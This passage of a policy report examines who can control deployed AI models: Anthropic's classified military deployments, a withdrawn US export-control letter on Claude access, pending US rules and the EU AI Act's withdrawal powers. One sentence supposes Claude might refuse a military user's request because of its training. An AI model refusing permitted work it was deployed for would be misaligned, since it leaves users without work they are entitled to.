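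Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's government business, told the California court in a sworn statement that the company could not log into such a system to change or disable a model, and could not see what military users typed. He said the company needed approval from the government and the cloud provider to update the model. Ramasamy works for one of the parties, but his account fits how isolated networks operate. The government also controls the network and could have shown the court any hidden connection it found.

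A developer still has two kinds of influence. The effects of its training stay in the weights, so Claude might refuse a request during an operation without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The developer can also decline to supply newer versions, which leaves the military with a model that gradually becomes outdated. Neither lets the developer shut the model off, and the military can test for refusals before it relies on the model.

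So the Pentagon had little reason to fear a remote shutdown. Anthropic had no way to check whether anyone was keeping to its limits. Those limits depended on the contract, the model's trained refusals, and the honesty of people whose work is secret. Anthropic is in a similar position on Bedrock, but there AWS can at least look for misuse and suspend an account. On a classified network, the customer is also the main authority on what counts as misuse.

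OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said it would keep its models in the cloud, run its own safety systems around them and involve staff with security clearances. Cleared staff could in principle notice a forbidden use, while training alone cannot guarantee that a model will. Outsiders cannot check how much those staff see or what they could do about an order they thought was wrong.

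Some government use is open to outside review. In September, AWS began offering Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, its separate American regions for government customers and their contractors (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's usual retention and review rules for the model apply there too, so an agency that buys it has accepted some monitoring. Those rules would be much harder to apply on a network that the reviewer is not allowed to enter.

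### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown both find this legal basis novel, for three main reasons.

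First, export law controls technology in the sense of information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The letter didn't name any such item. A rule from the Biden administration would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025.

A person who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights. The department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The government could argue that access gradually gives the technology away, because users can distil a model from its answers. But the rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the risk of reconstruction doesn't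 bring object code under those rules, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should bring a chat with Fable under them.

The third problem is scope, because a rule about military intelligence in a few countries is an odd basis for excluding a Canadian lawyer. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what Mythos can reportedly do.

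A narrower order would have had a stronger legal basis, because copying the weights to a data centre abroad looks much more like an export than using a server in Virginia to answer a prompt does. The government may therefore have the most legal power over models that clouds host in other countries, which customers there often choose so that they depend less on the United States.

The department withdrew the order after three weeks, before any court had ruled on these issues. The withdrawal may make Legion Legaltech's suit moot. Members of Congress asked about the order's legal basis in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export office, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power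 Over AI Models* (2026) reports that developers and customers worried the government would intervene again. The withdrawal does not prevent this, and another short order could also achieve its purpose before a court reviewed it.

### Two American proposals

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the main legal question by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to items that export law already covers. The House passed it in January 2026, and Mayer Brown described it as still pending at the end of June. Its sponsors were thinking mostly of Chinese companies that use foreign data centres to rent advanced chips they could not legally buy. If it became law, cloud providers would be the obvious companies to regulate. It would cover chatting with a model only if the model itself was a controlled item, so the first of the three problems would remain. The bill also weakens the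 government's position on the June order, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the department already had.

The other proposal is a customer-identification rule for clouds, which the department published in January 2024. It would require American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The American companies would also have to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in early 2026.

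The rule would apply to services on which customers can run software they choose, such as rented servers. It seems not to cover services that only answer prompts with a ready-made model, so Bedrock's model service might be exempt even though Amazon's server rental would not be. A gateway would probably be exempt for the same reason. Even if the rule covered these services, it would have helped little in June. It would require a cloud to identify its customer, which is usually a company, but Anthropic needed to know the citizenship of each employee using the model.

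### Europe's power to restrict a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the developer and test the model. If it finds a breach, or a serious risk across the EU, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

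The procedure is much slower than Washington's was. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding promises instead of an order. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it decides, though it can shorten this in an emergency. A dangerous model could stay on sale during that time. But the developer would know the accusations against it and could dispute the evidence and challenge the decision in court.

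These duties fall on the company that develops a model or sells it under its own name. A cloud or gateway that passes on Claude unchanged is not the model's provider, though it could become the provider by altering the model substantially. If the Commission wanted Claude withdrawn from Europe, it would therefore order Anthropic to withdraw it, and Anthropic would have to get Amazon, Google and Microsoft to carry out the order.

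| Power | Status | What developers must do | What intermediaries must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | In force from 12 to 30 June 2026, then withdrawn | Get a licence before giving foreign nationals access | The letter named none, but helping with a known breach of export law is itself illegal |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Contested in two courts since March 2026 | Nothing directly; the developer loses military business | Defence contractors must keep Claude out of Pentagon work |
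| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; pending at the end of June 2026 | Depends on the rules that follow | Clouds would probably need licences for some foreign customers |
| Customer-identification rule | Proposed in January 2024 | Nothing, unless they also rent out computing | Clouds would verify foreign customers and report some training |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Provide information, reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model | Nothing directly, unless they alter the model substantially |

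AWS had little choice in June because of the ban on helping with a known breach. Once it knew about the letter, it could have faced penalties for continuing to serve Fable to a customer in Stockholm. The European rules have no such ban for a cloud that only resells a model. If Anthropic ignored a Commission order, or went bankrupt while copies of Claude were still running on Bedrock, the Commission would have to find another law to make Amazon switch them off.
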